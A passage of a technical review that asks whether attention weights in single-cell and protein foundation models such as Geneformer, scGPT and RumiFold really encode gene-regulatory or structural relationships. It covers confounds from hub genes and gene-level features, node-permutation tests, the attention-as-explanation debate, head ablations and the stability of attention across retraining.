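Geneformer's 324 heads had AUCs from 0.34 to 0.75 against TRRUST, with a mean of 0.58 and a standard deviation of 0.07. The highest of 324 draws from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would be around 0.78. The top head, at 0.75, is therefore not an outlier, and these figures give little reason to call it a specialised "regulatory head".

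### Pairs that share a node

The estimate of 0.04 treats every pair as independent evidence, which is wrong in a network because each node appears in many pairs. Each of the 83 dormitory residents, for example, is in 164 ordered pairs. If the model happens to give one popular resident high scores with everybody, many comparisons are correct for the same reason.

Suppose each node in the hub network gets a random number drawn from a bell curve, and each pair's score is the sum of its two numbers. These scores are meaningless, and their AUC depends mostly on the numbers drawn for the five hubs. The AUC's standard deviation over repeated draws is about 0.09, whereas a calculation that treats the pairs as independent gives 0.02. By that calculation, an AUC of 0.67 is about eight standard deviations above 0.5, but these random scores would reach it about one time in forty.

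The remedy is to permute the nodes instead of the pairs. The analyst keeps the score table fixed and shuffles the names in the reference graph, so that Ana's whole row and column move to Ben, Ben's move to Cleo, and so on. Every shuffled graph has the same structure as the real one, including its hubs, but any match between its edges and the scores is due to chance. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose AUC is at least as high as the real graph's. Network researchers call this the quadratic assignment procedure. For gene regulation, the analyst would shuffle the regulators and the targets separately.

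Node permutation gives a valid p-value, but it doesn't replace the degree-preserving null model. There are about 75 million ways to choose five nodes out of 100, so a score that only identifies a graph's five hubs will beat almost every permutation. The p-value correctly indicates that the scores and the graph are related, but it doesn't show that the relation is only about hubs.

A confidence interval for the AUC can be computed by resampling whole nodes. Each round draws 100 nodes with replacement, leaves out any pair made of two copies of the same node, and computes the AUC on the remaining pairs. Repeating this many times gives an interval that is appropriately wide when a few hubs supply most of the edges.

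Cells in gene data are also grouped, because many come from the same donor. Kendiukhov could identify the donor from correlation-based link scores with an AUC of at least 0.85 in immune tissue from 21 people. Balancing the donors reversed the sign of 17% of the links in that dataset. An interval computed by resampling genes while treating all cells as independent would leave out this source of error.

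### When true edges are missing from the labels

Real links that a gene database leaves out count as non-edges. Suppose that a fraction $f$ of the labelled non-edges are really edges, and that their scores have the same distribution as those of the recorded edges. A comparison between a recorded edge and a labelled non-edge then has two possible forms. With probability $1-f$ the non-edge is real, and the edge wins with a probability equal to the true AUC. With probability $f$ it is an unrecorded edge, and each of the two is equally likely to score higher. So

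$$\text{AUC}_{\text{measured}} = (1-f)\,\text{AUC} + \frac{f}{2}$$

Missing edges hardly change the AUC in a sparse graph. If a million pairs include 2,000 true edges and the database records only half of them, the 1,000 missing edges make up 0.1% of the pairs labelled as non-edges, and a true AUC of 0.80 would be measured as 0.7997. Precision falls far more. If a list of 500 pairs contains 100 true edges, only about 50 of them will be in the database, so the measured precision will be 10% instead of 20%.

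Unrecorded edges lower the AUC more in a dense graph. With 100 pairs, 50 true edges and 25 of them recorded, a third of the labelled non-edges are true edges, and the AUC drops from 0.80 to 0.70.

All this depends on the recorded edges being a fair sample, and for genes they probably aren't. Researchers have studied some genes much more than others, often ones that are very active or involved in disease. If a model also gives high scores to very active genes, recorded edges will tend to outscore unrecorded ones. Suppose recorded edges have an AUC of 0.80 against true non-edges, unrecorded edges have 0.55, and there are nine unrecorded edges for each recorded one. The AUC over all true edges is 0.575, but the test will still give about 0.80, because sparsity protects the AUC from mislabelled non-edges without correcting for a biased sample of edges.

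People may have found some TRRUST links through co-expression (two genes being active in the same cells), which would make the test circular. To check this, Kendiukhov kept only links with a known direction, activation or repression, which left 33 of 61 usable links. The overall AUC fell from 0.764 to 0.736, while the average within each regulator's own list barely changed, from 0.692 to 0.682. Kendiukhov attributes the overall fall to the loss of hubs such as GATA1, which went from 18 targets to 5. This result eases the concern about circularity, but it can't settle the question of well-studied genes, because links with a known direction are likely to be among the best studied.

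### Predicting which genes respond

Kendiukhov published two versions of this work in 2026. The title of the February version claims that attention captures co-expression rather than unique regulatory signal. In July, Kendiukhov narrowed the claim in *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* (2026) and separated the question of whether attention matches regulatory links in databases from the question of whether it predicts which genes respond when an experimenter changes another gene's activity. The best-known numbers, 0.704 and 0.703, are for the second question.

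The main data come from K562, a line of leukaemia cells, in which experimenters had turned down 2,024 genes one at a time. For each of 280 of these genes, Kendiukhov ranked about 2,000 others by their attention scores with that gene in undisturbed cells, and computed an AUC for picking out the genes whose activity had changed. A second dataset used RPE1, a line of cells from the retina. The baselines were correlation and three properties of the responding gene alone: the variance of its activity, its average activity, and its dropout rate, meaning the share of cells in which measurement failed to detect it.

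| Score | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Dropout rate | 0.81 | 0.797 |
| Average activity | 0.84 | 0.851 |
| Variance | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| All three gene-level features | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change from adding attention to them | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

The single-feature figures for K562 cover 151 perturbed genes instead of 280, but the smaller gene set can't explain such a large gap.

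Variance ranks the genes in the same order whichever gene the experimenter turned down, so the ranking can't contain any information about which gene regulates which. Its AUC is still well above attention's. This is the hub example in real data, with genes that respond to almost anything as the hubs. Genes whose activity varies a lot are also easier to detect as changed. An AUC of 0.70 on this task is therefore no evidence of a regulatory map.

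The 559,720 pairs in the K562 regression come from only 280 perturbed genes and 1,999 possible responders. Kendiukhov uses the number of pairs to claim more than 99% power to detect a gain of 0.005, which overstates the amount of independent evidence. The confidence interval for the gain, −0.001 to 0.000, is more convincing because it comes from resampling whole perturbations, though the responding genes stay the same each time. Attention also added little with the data split by responding gene, with decision trees instead of logistic regression, and with AUPRC as the metric, where the largest gain was 0.009.

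Attention that identified direct regulatory targets well, but imperfectly, could easily add too little to the AUC to notice. On average, 2.8% of the genes, or about 56, respond to a perturbation, and most of them may be reacting indirectly, through a chain of other genes. If 5% of the responders, about three genes, were direct targets and attention ranked those three at the very top, the AUC would rise by only about 0.05 × 0.105, or 0.005, because gene-level features already rank a typical responder above 89.5% of the non-responders. Kendiukhov accepts that the result doesn't rule out a sparse signal of this kind.

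The July version adds a positive control, in which 20 simulated regulators each control six to eight of 300 genes. Adding pair scores in this simulation raised the AUC by between 0.45 and 0.52, so the analysis can detect a planted signal. But Kendiukhov had rescaled every simulated gene to the same variance, which made the gene-level features nearly uninformative. A harder control would plant a weak pair signal in data where gene-level features already reach an AUC of 0.895.

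The most obvious evidence on the other side is attention's large lead over correlation in RPE1, 0.09 over more than a thousand perturbed genes. Part of that lead depends on the layer. The 0.09 comes from layer 15, which had done best in K562. At layer 13, which Kendiukhov had chosen beforehand using brain cells, the lead was only 0.036.

The gene-level controls account for nearly all of the rest. When Kendiukhov compared responding genes only with non-responding genes of similar variance, average activity and dropout, attention's AUC in RPE1 fell to 0.568 and correlation's to 0.561. In K562, attention kept an AUC of 0.609 after matching, but it still added no predictive value beyond the gene-level features. Attention seems to beat correlation in RPE1 because it is a better proxy for how readily a gene responds.

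The choice of background genes also changes whether attention or correlation scores higher. For 418 of the perturbed RPE1 genes, Kendiukhov ranked the other genes from two different lists. With 3,309 genes on the list, correlation had a slightly higher AUC than attention, at 0.723 against 0.699. With only the 2,000 most variable genes, attention had a much higher AUC, at 0.762 against 0.593. Kendiukhov presents this as a sign that attention's advantage is robust, but it seems at least as good a reason not to trust either ranking without the gene-level baselines.

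Testing on held-out genes is a good control against a lucky choice of layer, but it can't show that the choice will work in a different experiment. In a K562 experiment that turned genes down, Kendiukhov chose the best layer on four fifths of the perturbed genes, scored it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this five times. Layer 15 was chosen every time and beat correlation by 0.040. The advantage reversed in another K562 experiment, which turned genes up.

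### Matching known regulators to their targets

Attention does better when the labels are regulatory links from TRRUST. In K562 cells, Geneformer's layer 15 (counting from 0) had an AUC of 0.750, compared with 0.649 for correlation on the same links. That layer was the best of 18, so the 0.708 from layer 13, which Kendiukhov had picked in advance, is a fairer figure, and it is still higher than correlation. A separate analysis of the same layer and cell line gives 0.66, so the lead over correlation isn't very secure.

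Kendiukhov reports two seemingly incompatible results for how much of this match remains after controlling for expression. The signal fell by 76% in one analysis, but 97% of it remained in another.

The two analyses removed different things. In the first, Kendiukhov predicted each attention score from the expression features of the genes involved and kept only what the prediction left unexplained. The AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.54, which is the source of the 76% figure. The second analysis removed the correlation between the two genes' activity, and the association between attention and TRRUST links fell 3%, from 0.363 to 0.353.

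So most of the match comes from properties of single genes, and very little from the two genes being active together. This is hard to reconcile with the February title. Co-expression explained only 10% to 18% of the variation in attention scores within a tissue, and removing it barely changed the match. The supplement acknowledges this and restates the claim as redundancy with gene-level features. The July version cites the 97% as evidence that late layers capture regulatory structure "beyond co-expression". That is true in a narrow sense, but it doesn't rule out the single-gene explanation.

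Both versions say in the main text that degree alone, measured with a degree-preserving null model, gives an AUC of 0.69 against an observed 0.76. That paragraph of the paper is mostly about attention, but a table in the supplement shows that these figures are for correlation scores. For attention in K562, the null model gave 0.63 against an observed 0.66. Kendiukhov reports this difference of two standard deviations as significant (p = 0.023 before correcting for the number of tests). Degree accounts for about 0.13 of the 0.16 by which the observed AUC exceeds chance, leaving 0.03 that could reflect specific links.

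The kidney runs of scGPT had no such control, and their AUC rose to 0.93 even as the top of the ranking got worse. On brain tissue, scGPT's AUC was between 0.46 and 0.51. Both tests compared attention with TRRUST, and a difference this large suggests that the AUC depends heavily on which genes and links are in the test.

A low AUC can also come from a problem with the reference graph. On another set of brain cells, Kendiukhov compared attention with correlation, mutual information and two dedicated programs for inferring gene networks, GENIE3 and GRNBoost2. All five had AUCs between 0.518 and 0.526. When every method fails equally, the most likely problem is that the database lists links that aren't active in that tissue, or that the data are too poor for any method to find the links.

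The July version adds the best evidence for pair-specific information. Kendiukhov computed a separate AUC for each of the nine transcription factors (proteins that switch other genes on or off) with at least four usable targets in TRRUST. At layer 13 the average was 0.654 (confidence interval 0.594 to 0.717), and all nine were above 0.5. Because each factor's targets are ranked only against that factor's non-targets, a high score for hub regulators can't produce this result.

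The result could still come from the targets. If known targets tend to be active, well-studied genes, any ranking that favors such genes would score above 0.5 for all nine factors. Ranking the same targets by variance or average activity would test this. The RPE1 results are less encouraging. Over 54 factors, the average AUC was 0.559 for attention and 0.540 for correlation, and the individual values varied widely.

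These controls arguably remove too much. A gene's activity may vary a lot because several regulators control it, in which case controlling for variance also removes some of the real regulation. A regulator's degree is also a biological fact. The gene-level controls are therefore too strict for testing whether attention contains any information about regulation, but they are right for testing whether it can show that one particular gene regulates another, which is how most people would use an extracted network.

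### The case for reading gene networks from attention

Geneformer was trained on about 30 million cells, and its attention weights reportedly learned to encode the hierarchy of gene networks without any labels. A later paper by the same team, *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions*, gives the main argument for this approach. Mapping a gene network by traditional methods takes a lot of data, which doesn't exist for rare diseases or for tissues that doctors can't easily sample. A model that has already learned from millions of other cells might need far less.

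Their claim is closer to Kendiukhov's findings than it appears, because a hierarchy describes how central each gene is, which is a property of single genes. The hub score in the 100-node network would describe the hierarchy perfectly. Attention could therefore be good at identifying central genes even if it is poor at predicting what they regulate.

In an interview in *Current opinions on large cellular models*, Geneformer's lead author says the model outperformed random forests, support vector machines and logistic regression across its applications. The most impressive result is a transcription factor that the team found by simulating perturbations, which means changing the model's input and observing the effect. Experiments then confirmed that the factor is critical for heart muscle cells to generate force. This result supports the model's predictions, but it gives little evidence about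 whether anyone can read a gene network from the attention weights.

The evidence for scGPT comes from a different procedure than most evaluations use. The review *Advancing bioinformatics with language models* demonstrates it on cells in which experimenters had repressed a transcription factor. The analyst averages the attention weights separately over those cells and over control cells, compares the two averages, and lists the 20 genes whose attention changed most. For the factor BHLHE40, the review checks this list against known targets.

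Comparing two conditions controls for much of the hub problem, because a gene that gets a lot of attention in every cell gets it in both conditions, and subtracting one from the other largely cancels it. Kendiukhov's main tests used attention in undisturbed cells, so scGPT's defenders can fairly object that those tests evaluated a different method. However, the two-condition comparison needs cells in which someone has already repressed the factor. Those cells show directly which genes changed, so the baseline to beat is ranking genes by the measured change. One factor and 20 genes are also far too few to establish how well the method works in general.

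Kalfon, Samaran and colleagues (2025), in *scPRINT*, tested both models independently of Kendiukhov, but they had a stake in the result because they were presenting a rival model. They extracted one network for each of 26 cell types and compared it with Omnipath, a collection of about 90,000 mostly literature-based links. scGPT recovered 42% more of these links than GENIE3, and scPRINT 67% more. The central genes in scGPT's networks were often transcription factors, which is again evidence about hierarchy. Kalfon and colleagues also checked whether each factor's links pointed to its experimentally supported targets. scGPT showed no enrichment in any of the 26 cell types, while scPRINT did for 20% of factors.

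Kalfon and colleagues then used stricter labels from embryonic stem cells, keeping only links that appeared both in perturbation experiments and in measurements of where each transcription factor binds to DNA. On this test scGPT, Geneformer and, in a few cases, scPRINT did worse than random guessing. Only a few dozen factors have labels, so the results vary a lot. Some of these factors have many targets and others have none, and Kalfon and colleagues warn that a method could do well by predicting only the highly connected ones. The hub network has the same weakness.

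One of their choices shows how much the shape of a reference graph can matter. They transposed the networks, reversing each link, for Omnipath, where many regulators have only a few targets, but not for the stem-cell labels, where some regulators have very many. They explain the choice by how each row of scores is normalised, and it may well be sensible. But an analyst who chooses the direction after looking at the degrees in the reference graph has already used some information from the labels.

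Kalfon and colleagues' results on head selection are useful because they had three reference graphs. They selected scPRINT's heads using half the links in a graph and reused those heads elsewhere. Heads chosen on half of Omnipath improved the match with Omnipath across cell types, but helped little or not at all with the stem-cell labels or a large K562 perturbation dataset. They also found that the three graphs barely overlap. On the K562 data, GENIE3 beat the plain average of scPRINT's heads, and scPRINT beat GENIE3 only after they chose its heads using the K562 labels.

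Holding back half the links is also a weaker safeguard than it looks if the split is made link by link. A factor with 200 targets will have about 100 in each half, so heads that just favour that factor will do well on both. Splitting by factor, so that all of a factor's links fall in the same half, removes this problem.

The same questions apply to programs that don't use pretrained attention. *scMINER* reports an AUC of 0.69 for its mutual-information method in predicting the effects of gene knockouts, compared with 0.65 for GENIE3, 0.57 for GRNBoost2 and 0.52 for PIDC. These figures come from other cells, so they can't be compared with Geneformer's 0.704. But variance alone reached 0.881 on a very similar task, and a ranking of network methods means little without that baseline.

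Newer models bring in more information about regulation from the start. *Central Dogma Transformer II* describes a model trained on about 60,000 K562 cells from a perturbation experiment, and reports that its attention maps recover known regulatory elements without supervision. This follows Kendiukhov's recommendation to train on interventions and not just on undisturbed cells. For a drug target held out of training, the model's predicted effects agreed with clinical and preclinical findings in five of ten functional categories, which is hard to judge without knowing how many would agree by chance.

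Researchers can also look for regulatory signal elsewhere in the network. *Residual-stream geometry of single-cell foundation models carries incremental gene-regulatory signal across tissues* reports added signal in the representations passed between layers, so these models may have learned something about regulation even when their attention scores fail the test.

*Regulatory-prior-guided attention preserves biological structure during unpaired single-cell RNA–ATAC integration* uses a supplied list of likely links between genes and nearby stretches of DNA to guide attention. The strongest attention links matched a separately inferred set of links well. A model that starts from a good list is very likely to match a similar one, so the baseline is the supplied list, scored against the same reference before any training.

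## Whether agreement with known relationships makes attention an explanation

Even if an attention map passes every control in the previous section, its match with known relationships doesn't show that the network uses them to reach its outputs. Such a map has a high AUC, it adds information beyond correlation and the properties of single genes, and a degree-preserving null model can't reproduce it. But the AUC depends only on the attention weights and the labels, so calculating it doesn't involve the network's output.

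An attention head's weights can match a protein's contacts perfectly, with an AUC of 1, even if the head has no effect on the network's predictions. Setting the head's output matrix to zero stops anything the head collects from reaching the rest of the network. The attention weights stay the same because the network computes them from queries and keys before that step, so the AUC is still 1.

An explanation is faithful, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, if it accurately describes the process that produced the output. If attention faithfully explains a prediction, changing an element with a large weight should affect the prediction more than changing one with a small weight. Agreement with a database or a measured structure can make an explanation more convincing, but only an intervention on the network or its input can test for this difference in effect.

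### The debate over attention in language models

In 2019, language researchers began arguing about whether attention explains a model's predictions, mostly over text classifiers simpler than transformers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word, in this case both forwards and backwards. Each network produces a vector for each word, gives each vector an attention weight, and predicts from the weighted sum.

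They first compared the ranking of words by attention with two rankings by importance, one based on the gradient and the other on the change in the prediction when they removed the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On film reviews, the average tau between attention and gradients was 0.37, so the rankings agreed on a little over two thirds of the pairs, compared with the half expected by chance. On posts about hockey and baseball, the average was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other.

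They then shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times, keeping the word vectors fixed. The prediction often barely changed, even when one word had held a very large weight. In one negative review, attention had favoured the word "waste", but shuffling changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. For the same review, they found a set that favoured "was" and gave the same prediction.

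The formula for the prediction helps to show what these experiments mean:

$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t s_t\Big)$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the weight on word $t$, $s_t$ is the score that the word's vector would produce by itself, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability. If every $s_t$ is −4.6, the prediction is 0.01 whatever the weights are. Scores can become this similar because an LSTM's vector for one word also contains information about other words. Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing caused the weak correlations. When they used a simple encoder that processes each word separately, tau on film reviews rose to about 0.65.

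The search for alternative weights is weaker evidence than the shuffling. Suppose three words have scores of 2, 0 and −2. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give a total of 0.6, but so do weights of 0.3, 0.7 and 0. The second set puts most of its weight on a different word, yet attention clearly matters here, because reordering the original weights can give totals from −0.6 to 0.6. A review of 179 words, the average length in the larger film dataset, has far more weights to adjust and still only one total to preserve.

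Jain and Wallace reported an exception. When a network classified a hospital patient as diabetic, correctly or not, shuffling the attention usually changed the prediction a lot, probably because a few words were strong evidence of the disease. They also conceded that gradients and word removal aren't ground truth, that irrelevant words may lower tau, and that a prediction can have several valid explanations.

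Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, also edited the attention weights of trained text classifiers and observed when the decisions changed. Larger weights tended to have larger effects, but rankings based on gradients often predicted those effects better. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance, a more moderate claim than the one in Jain and Wallace's title.

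Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had separated the weights from the network that learned to produce them. They first retrained the classifiers with equal weights on all words. On the hockey and baseball posts, F1 fell only from 0.942 to 0.934, so learned attention helped little, and they excluded that dataset from later tests. On the diabetes records, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

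They then trained complete networks to copy the original predictions while making their attention as different as possible. On all four remaining datasets, the new networks performed about as well as the originals, and their attention differed by an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.41 to 0.51, out of a maximum of 0.69. When networks were trained only to copy the predictions, their attention differed by 0.04 to 0.10.

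Finally, they gave the weights to a simpler classifier that sees each word in isolation. These are its F1 scores:

| Weights supplied to the simple classifier | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
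| From the network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were useful to a different classifier, so they weren't arbitrary. On three of the four datasets, the alternative weights were much less useful, and on both film datasets they were worse than equal weights.

This is good evidence that attention contains information about which words matter for the task. But like a high AUC, it doesn't show that the original network depends on that information. The networks trained to differ don't settle the question either, because each is a separate network whose attention could accurately describe how it reaches the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that such alternatives should worry anyone looking for a single faithful explanation, but argued that attention can still provide a plausible explanation.

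*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that researchers who want to know which input words mattered should use saliency methods, which were designed to measure that, rather than attention. The argument is strong for input words but weaker for pairs of residues, because a saliency score for each residue doesn't show which residues the network combined.

Bibal and colleagues reviewed the dispute in 2022 and found too little communication between the research areas working on it. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) described the dispute as unlikely to end soon. In 2026, Kendiukhov presented the Geneformer results as extending it to biology. The newer studies are more useful when they narrow the question to particular heads and a particular output, because attention can matter for one output and not for another.

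### How a large weight can have little effect

As Kobayashi and colleagues found, a large weight can multiply a very short value vector. A long vector can also have little effect if the next calculation ignores its direction. Suppose the next step reads only the first entry of each vector:

| Item | Attention weight | Value vector | Length of weighted vector | Effect on next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
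| **A** | 0.8 | (0.1, 5) | 4.0 | 0.08 |
| **B** | 0.2 | (3, 0) | 0.6 | 0.60 |

Item A has the larger weight and the longer weighted vector, but B has more than seven times A's effect. *Limitations of Deep Learning Attention Mechanisms in Clinical Research* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem in networks for medical records and recommends designs with no learned weights between the attention step and the output.

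Even that isn't enough if the inputs have very different scales. In the basic design they describe, attention multiplies the input values directly. They scaled recorded answers to between 0 and 1 but coded missing answers as 99,999. A weight of only 0.0001 on a missing answer would therefore contribute about 10, while a recorded answer can contribute at most 1.

Redundancy can also hide a head's role. If two heads supply the same evidence and later layers need only one of them, removing either head alone changes nothing, but removing both changes the output. An ablation with no effect therefore shows only that the network can work without that head. The network may still use the head when it is present.

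### Removing contact heads and regulatory heads

The clearest evidence that attention heads play a causal role comes from RumiFold, the chat model that Lu and colleagues taught to fold proteins. In the version trained only to fold, they set the output of the four best contact heads to zero and scored the predicted structures by lDDT, which measures from 0 to 1 how well a prediction reproduces the distances between nearby atoms. The score fell from 0.836 to 0.677. Zeroing four random heads instead left it at 0.832 on average, and none of the ten random draws took it below 0.805.

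This is a large loss from removing 4 of 1,152 heads. It is about the same size as the gap on a standard benchmark between the same version (0.792) and the weakest published model in the comparison (0.614). In the version that also answers questions, removing the four best contact heads lowered lDDT even more, from 0.826 to 0.444.

At 32 or more heads, however, removing those with the lowest contact scores did at least as much damage as removing those with the highest. Folding evidently also depends on heads that do something other than track contacts. High contact scores identified a few heads that matter, but a head with a low score wasn't necessarily dispensable.

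Heads that track contacts in every version of the model can still matter much more to some versions than to others. Removing the seven such heads that also match repeated words lowered lDDT by 0.18 in the versions trained only to fold, but by only 0.03 to 0.04 in the version that answers questions and its later variants. The smaller effect is still real, because removing seven random heads from the same layers lowered lDDT by at most 0.002 in those later versions.

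Lu and colleagues' experiment on questions about a protein is more specific. They left the folding step intact and disabled heads only while the model read a question about the structure it had predicted:

| Heads disabled while reading the question | Average error in distances (Å) | Correct on which segment is nearer | Correct on which amino acid is at a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 92% | 96% |
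| 7 contact heads that match repeated words | 6.6 | 81% | 96% |
| 7 random heads from the same layers | 2.6 | 91% | 96% |
| 3 other contact heads | 2.6 | 92% | 96% |

Without the seven heads, the model could still name the amino acid at a position but was much worse at judging distances. General damage to the network would probably have affected both abilities. Replacing the heads' outputs with their averages, a gentler change than setting them to zero, had nearly the same effect on distance judgments. The three other contact heads also track contacts in all eight versions of the model, yet disabling them made no difference to any of the answers.

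The Geneformer experiment had almost the opposite result. Removing the 50 heads that best matched TRRUST did not significantly change the AUC, whereas removing 20 random heads lowered it by 0.007. Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones.

Other results from the same experiment make this hard to accept. Removing 10 random heads lowered the AUC by 0.003, but removing 50 lowered it by only 0.0002, which isn't significant. If random heads were generally important, removing more of them should have lowered it more. The set of 20 may have included a few heads that mattered.

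The outcome measure is a bigger problem, because the AUC measures how well attention scores identify responding genes, not how accurate Geneformer's predictions are. With no heads removed, the AUC was 0.704, the figure for layer 13. Disabling every head in layer 14 or the feed-forward networks in layers 13 to 15 left it at exactly 0.704, whereas disabling the feed-forward network in layer 8 lowered it by 0.005. This is expected if the scores always came from layer 13, since later steps in the network cannot change the attention there.

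If so, the test was biased towards finding no effect for the regulatory heads. TRRUST agreement was highest in layers 15 and 16, so many of the 50 best heads were probably too late in the network to change the result. Random heads would be spread across all 18 layers, and about 14 of 20 would come before layer 13. The difference between regulatory and random heads could then be due to their positions in the network.

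This objection doesn't apply to the much larger shift in the network's raw outputs mentioned earlier. Kendiukhov produced that shift by replacing the attention weights in the ten best-matching heads with equal ones, which removes the pattern but keeps the value vectors. The shift shows that the regulatory heads affect the network's output, but not that they improve it. Later heads may also have a larger effect because fewer layers separate them from the output.

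| | RumiFold | Geneformer |
|---|---|---|
| Training task | Predict where each residue lies | Fill in hidden genes |
| Labels | Contacts in measured structures | Regulatory links recorded in a database |
| How the labels relate to the task | Correct positions determine the contacts | Regulatory links may help but aren't part of the answer |
| Outcome measured | Accuracy of the predicted structure | Ability of attention scores to identify responding genes |
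| Best-matching heads removed | 4 heads: 0.836 → 0.677 | 50 heads: 0.704 → 0.701 |
| Random heads removed | 4 heads: 0.836 → 0.832 | 20 heads: 0.704 → 0.697 |

The two studies therefore don't show that protein models use their attention and gene models don't. Lu and colleagues measured the output the model was trained to produce, and their labels follow directly from the correct answer. A comparable test of Geneformer would separately remove regulatory heads and random heads from the same layers, and measure how well the model fills in hidden genes in each case.

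Another limitation of both studies is that they remove whole heads. This shows that a head's output matters, but not that any one of its attention weights does. To use attention to explain a predicted contact between residues 12 and 70, a researcher would need to block attention between those two positions and check whether their predicted distance changes more than other distances do.

### Attention that lands on a lesion

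*Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection* (Alghamdi, Alsolami and Saleh, 2026) tested separately where attention falls and what effect it has. The network examines photographs of the retina for four signs of diabetic eye disease: microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels), haemorrhages, hard exudates (yellow patches) and soft exudates (pale patches). It has one learned query for each sign. Each query spreads its attention over a 32 × 32 grid covering the image, and the network uses the weighted result to predict whether that kind of lesion is present.

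They trained the network with and without an extra penalty that pushes each attention map towards lesions outlined by experts. For placement, they computed an AUC that compares the attention on lesion pixels with the attention on the rest of the retina. For effect, they gradually replaced the most-attended pixels with the retina's average colour and tracked the predicted probability of the lesion. The table gives three of the eight combinations of lesion and dataset, averaged over four training runs:

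| Lesion and dataset | Training on outlines | Detection AUC | Placement AUC | Average drop in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhages, DDR | Yes | 0.938 | 0.948 | 0.370 |
| | No | 0.938 | 0.780 | 0.211 |
| Microaneurysms, TJDR | Yes | 0.906 | 0.949 | 0.313 |
| | No | 0.906 | 0.751 | 0.267 |
| Hard exudates, TJDR | Yes | 0.896 | 0.982 | 0.164 |
| | No | 0.859 | 0.917 | 0.029 |

In the first two cases, the networks detected lesions equally well whether or not their attention fell on the lesions. Without the outlines, 16% to 31% of the attention fell on the black border around the retina. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because earlier layers let every part of the image exchange information. By the time the query reads the grid, a square on the border can contain evidence about a lesion elsewhere. Alghamdi and colleagues offer a similar explanation.

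Training on the outlines made the most-attended pixels more important to the prediction in all eight combinations, and the increase was significant in five. A reverse test started from a blurred photograph and restored the most-attended pixels first. For haemorrhages in DDR, the first tenth of the restored pixels covered 82% of the lesion area with outline training and 59% without it. But the average rise in probability was about the same (0.375 and 0.403), so some of the evidence apparently came from outside the lesions.

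The high placement AUC isn't surprising, because training directly rewarded it. The deletion test is more independent, but it changes the photograph instead of the attention weights. Erasing the areas the experts outlined would presumably lower the prediction too, even though the network doesn't use the outlines after training. The test is therefore good evidence that the network relies on the marked regions, but weaker evidence that it relies on them because attention is there. Changing the attention weights while leaving the photograph intact would test that directly.

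Good placement also didn't guarantee good detection. For microaneurysms in DDR, the placement AUC was 0.952 but the detection AUC was only 0.58. Nearly all the DDR images without microaneurysms contain haemorrhages, many of them small red dots that look like microaneurysms. The placement AUC doesn't reflect this problem because it covers only images that contain the lesion.

### Whether retraining gives the same attention

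An attention map from one trained network may not describe another network of the same design. Over the four runs without the outlines, the detection AUC for microaneurysms in TJDR had a standard deviation of only 0.010, but the placement AUC had a standard deviation of 0.141. This agrees with Haab and colleagues' "silent failures", in which equally accurate networks had very different attention. With the outlines, the standard deviation of the placement AUC fell to 0.002.

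Kim and colleagues found even less consistency in a simple medical task. They trained networks to identify people with diabetes from 127 survey and health variables, using records from 33,065 Koreans. They trained each design ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the data each time, and calculated the correlation between the attention weights of every two runs. They tried one attention layer and twenty, both with and without "uncertainty awareness", which draws each weight from a learned bell curve instead of computing a single value:

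| Design | Prediction AUC | Average correlation between runs | Concentration of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attention layer | 0.948 | 0.01 | 0.236 |
| Twenty attention layers | 0.968 | 0.10 | 0.048 |
| One layer, uncertainty-aware | 0.965 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Twenty layers, uncertainty-aware | 0.976 | 0.66 | 0.01 |

Concentration is the sum of the squared weights, which is 1 if one variable has all the attention and about 0.008 if all 127 have equal shares. Four equally weighted variables would give about the observed value of 0.236. Yet averaged over the ten runs, no variable had a weight above 0.062, so each run of the simplest design focused on a few variables, but not the same ones. Any two training sets had most of their people in common, so differences in the data are unlikely to explain all of the variation between runs.

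The much higher correlation of 0.99 came from a design in which the weights were nearly equal. The main exception was the amount of walking, with an average weight of 0.050, about six times an equal share. One variable that stands out in every run can produce a correlation close to 1 even if the order of the other 126 is random. Kim and colleagues also attribute the consistency to the even spread of the weights.

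Consistent attention also didn't match medical knowledge. Kim and colleagues deliberately included fasting blood glucose, a standard test for diabetes, but it wasn't among the six most-attended variables in any design. The networks could still have used it through a small weight, but there was no ablation to check. A network without attention had the highest prediction AUC, 0.977, so the task didn't require attention.

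Attention that changes when a network is retrained can still be faithful. When several variables contain the same information, two networks can rely on different ones, and each attention map can be accurate for its own network. But a researcher who wants to learn about diabetes, rather than about one trained network, can't use a finding that disappears on retraining. That researcher needs stable attention, although stability doesn't show that any of the networks use the variables they attend to.

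### What each combination of agreement and effect supports

When attention agrees closely with the known relationships and removing the matching heads makes the output worse, as in RumiFold, a researcher can say that those heads help produce the output. This claim covers only the output measured and the heads removed. Explaining a single prediction also requires intervening on the particular pair, and even then other heads may contribute.

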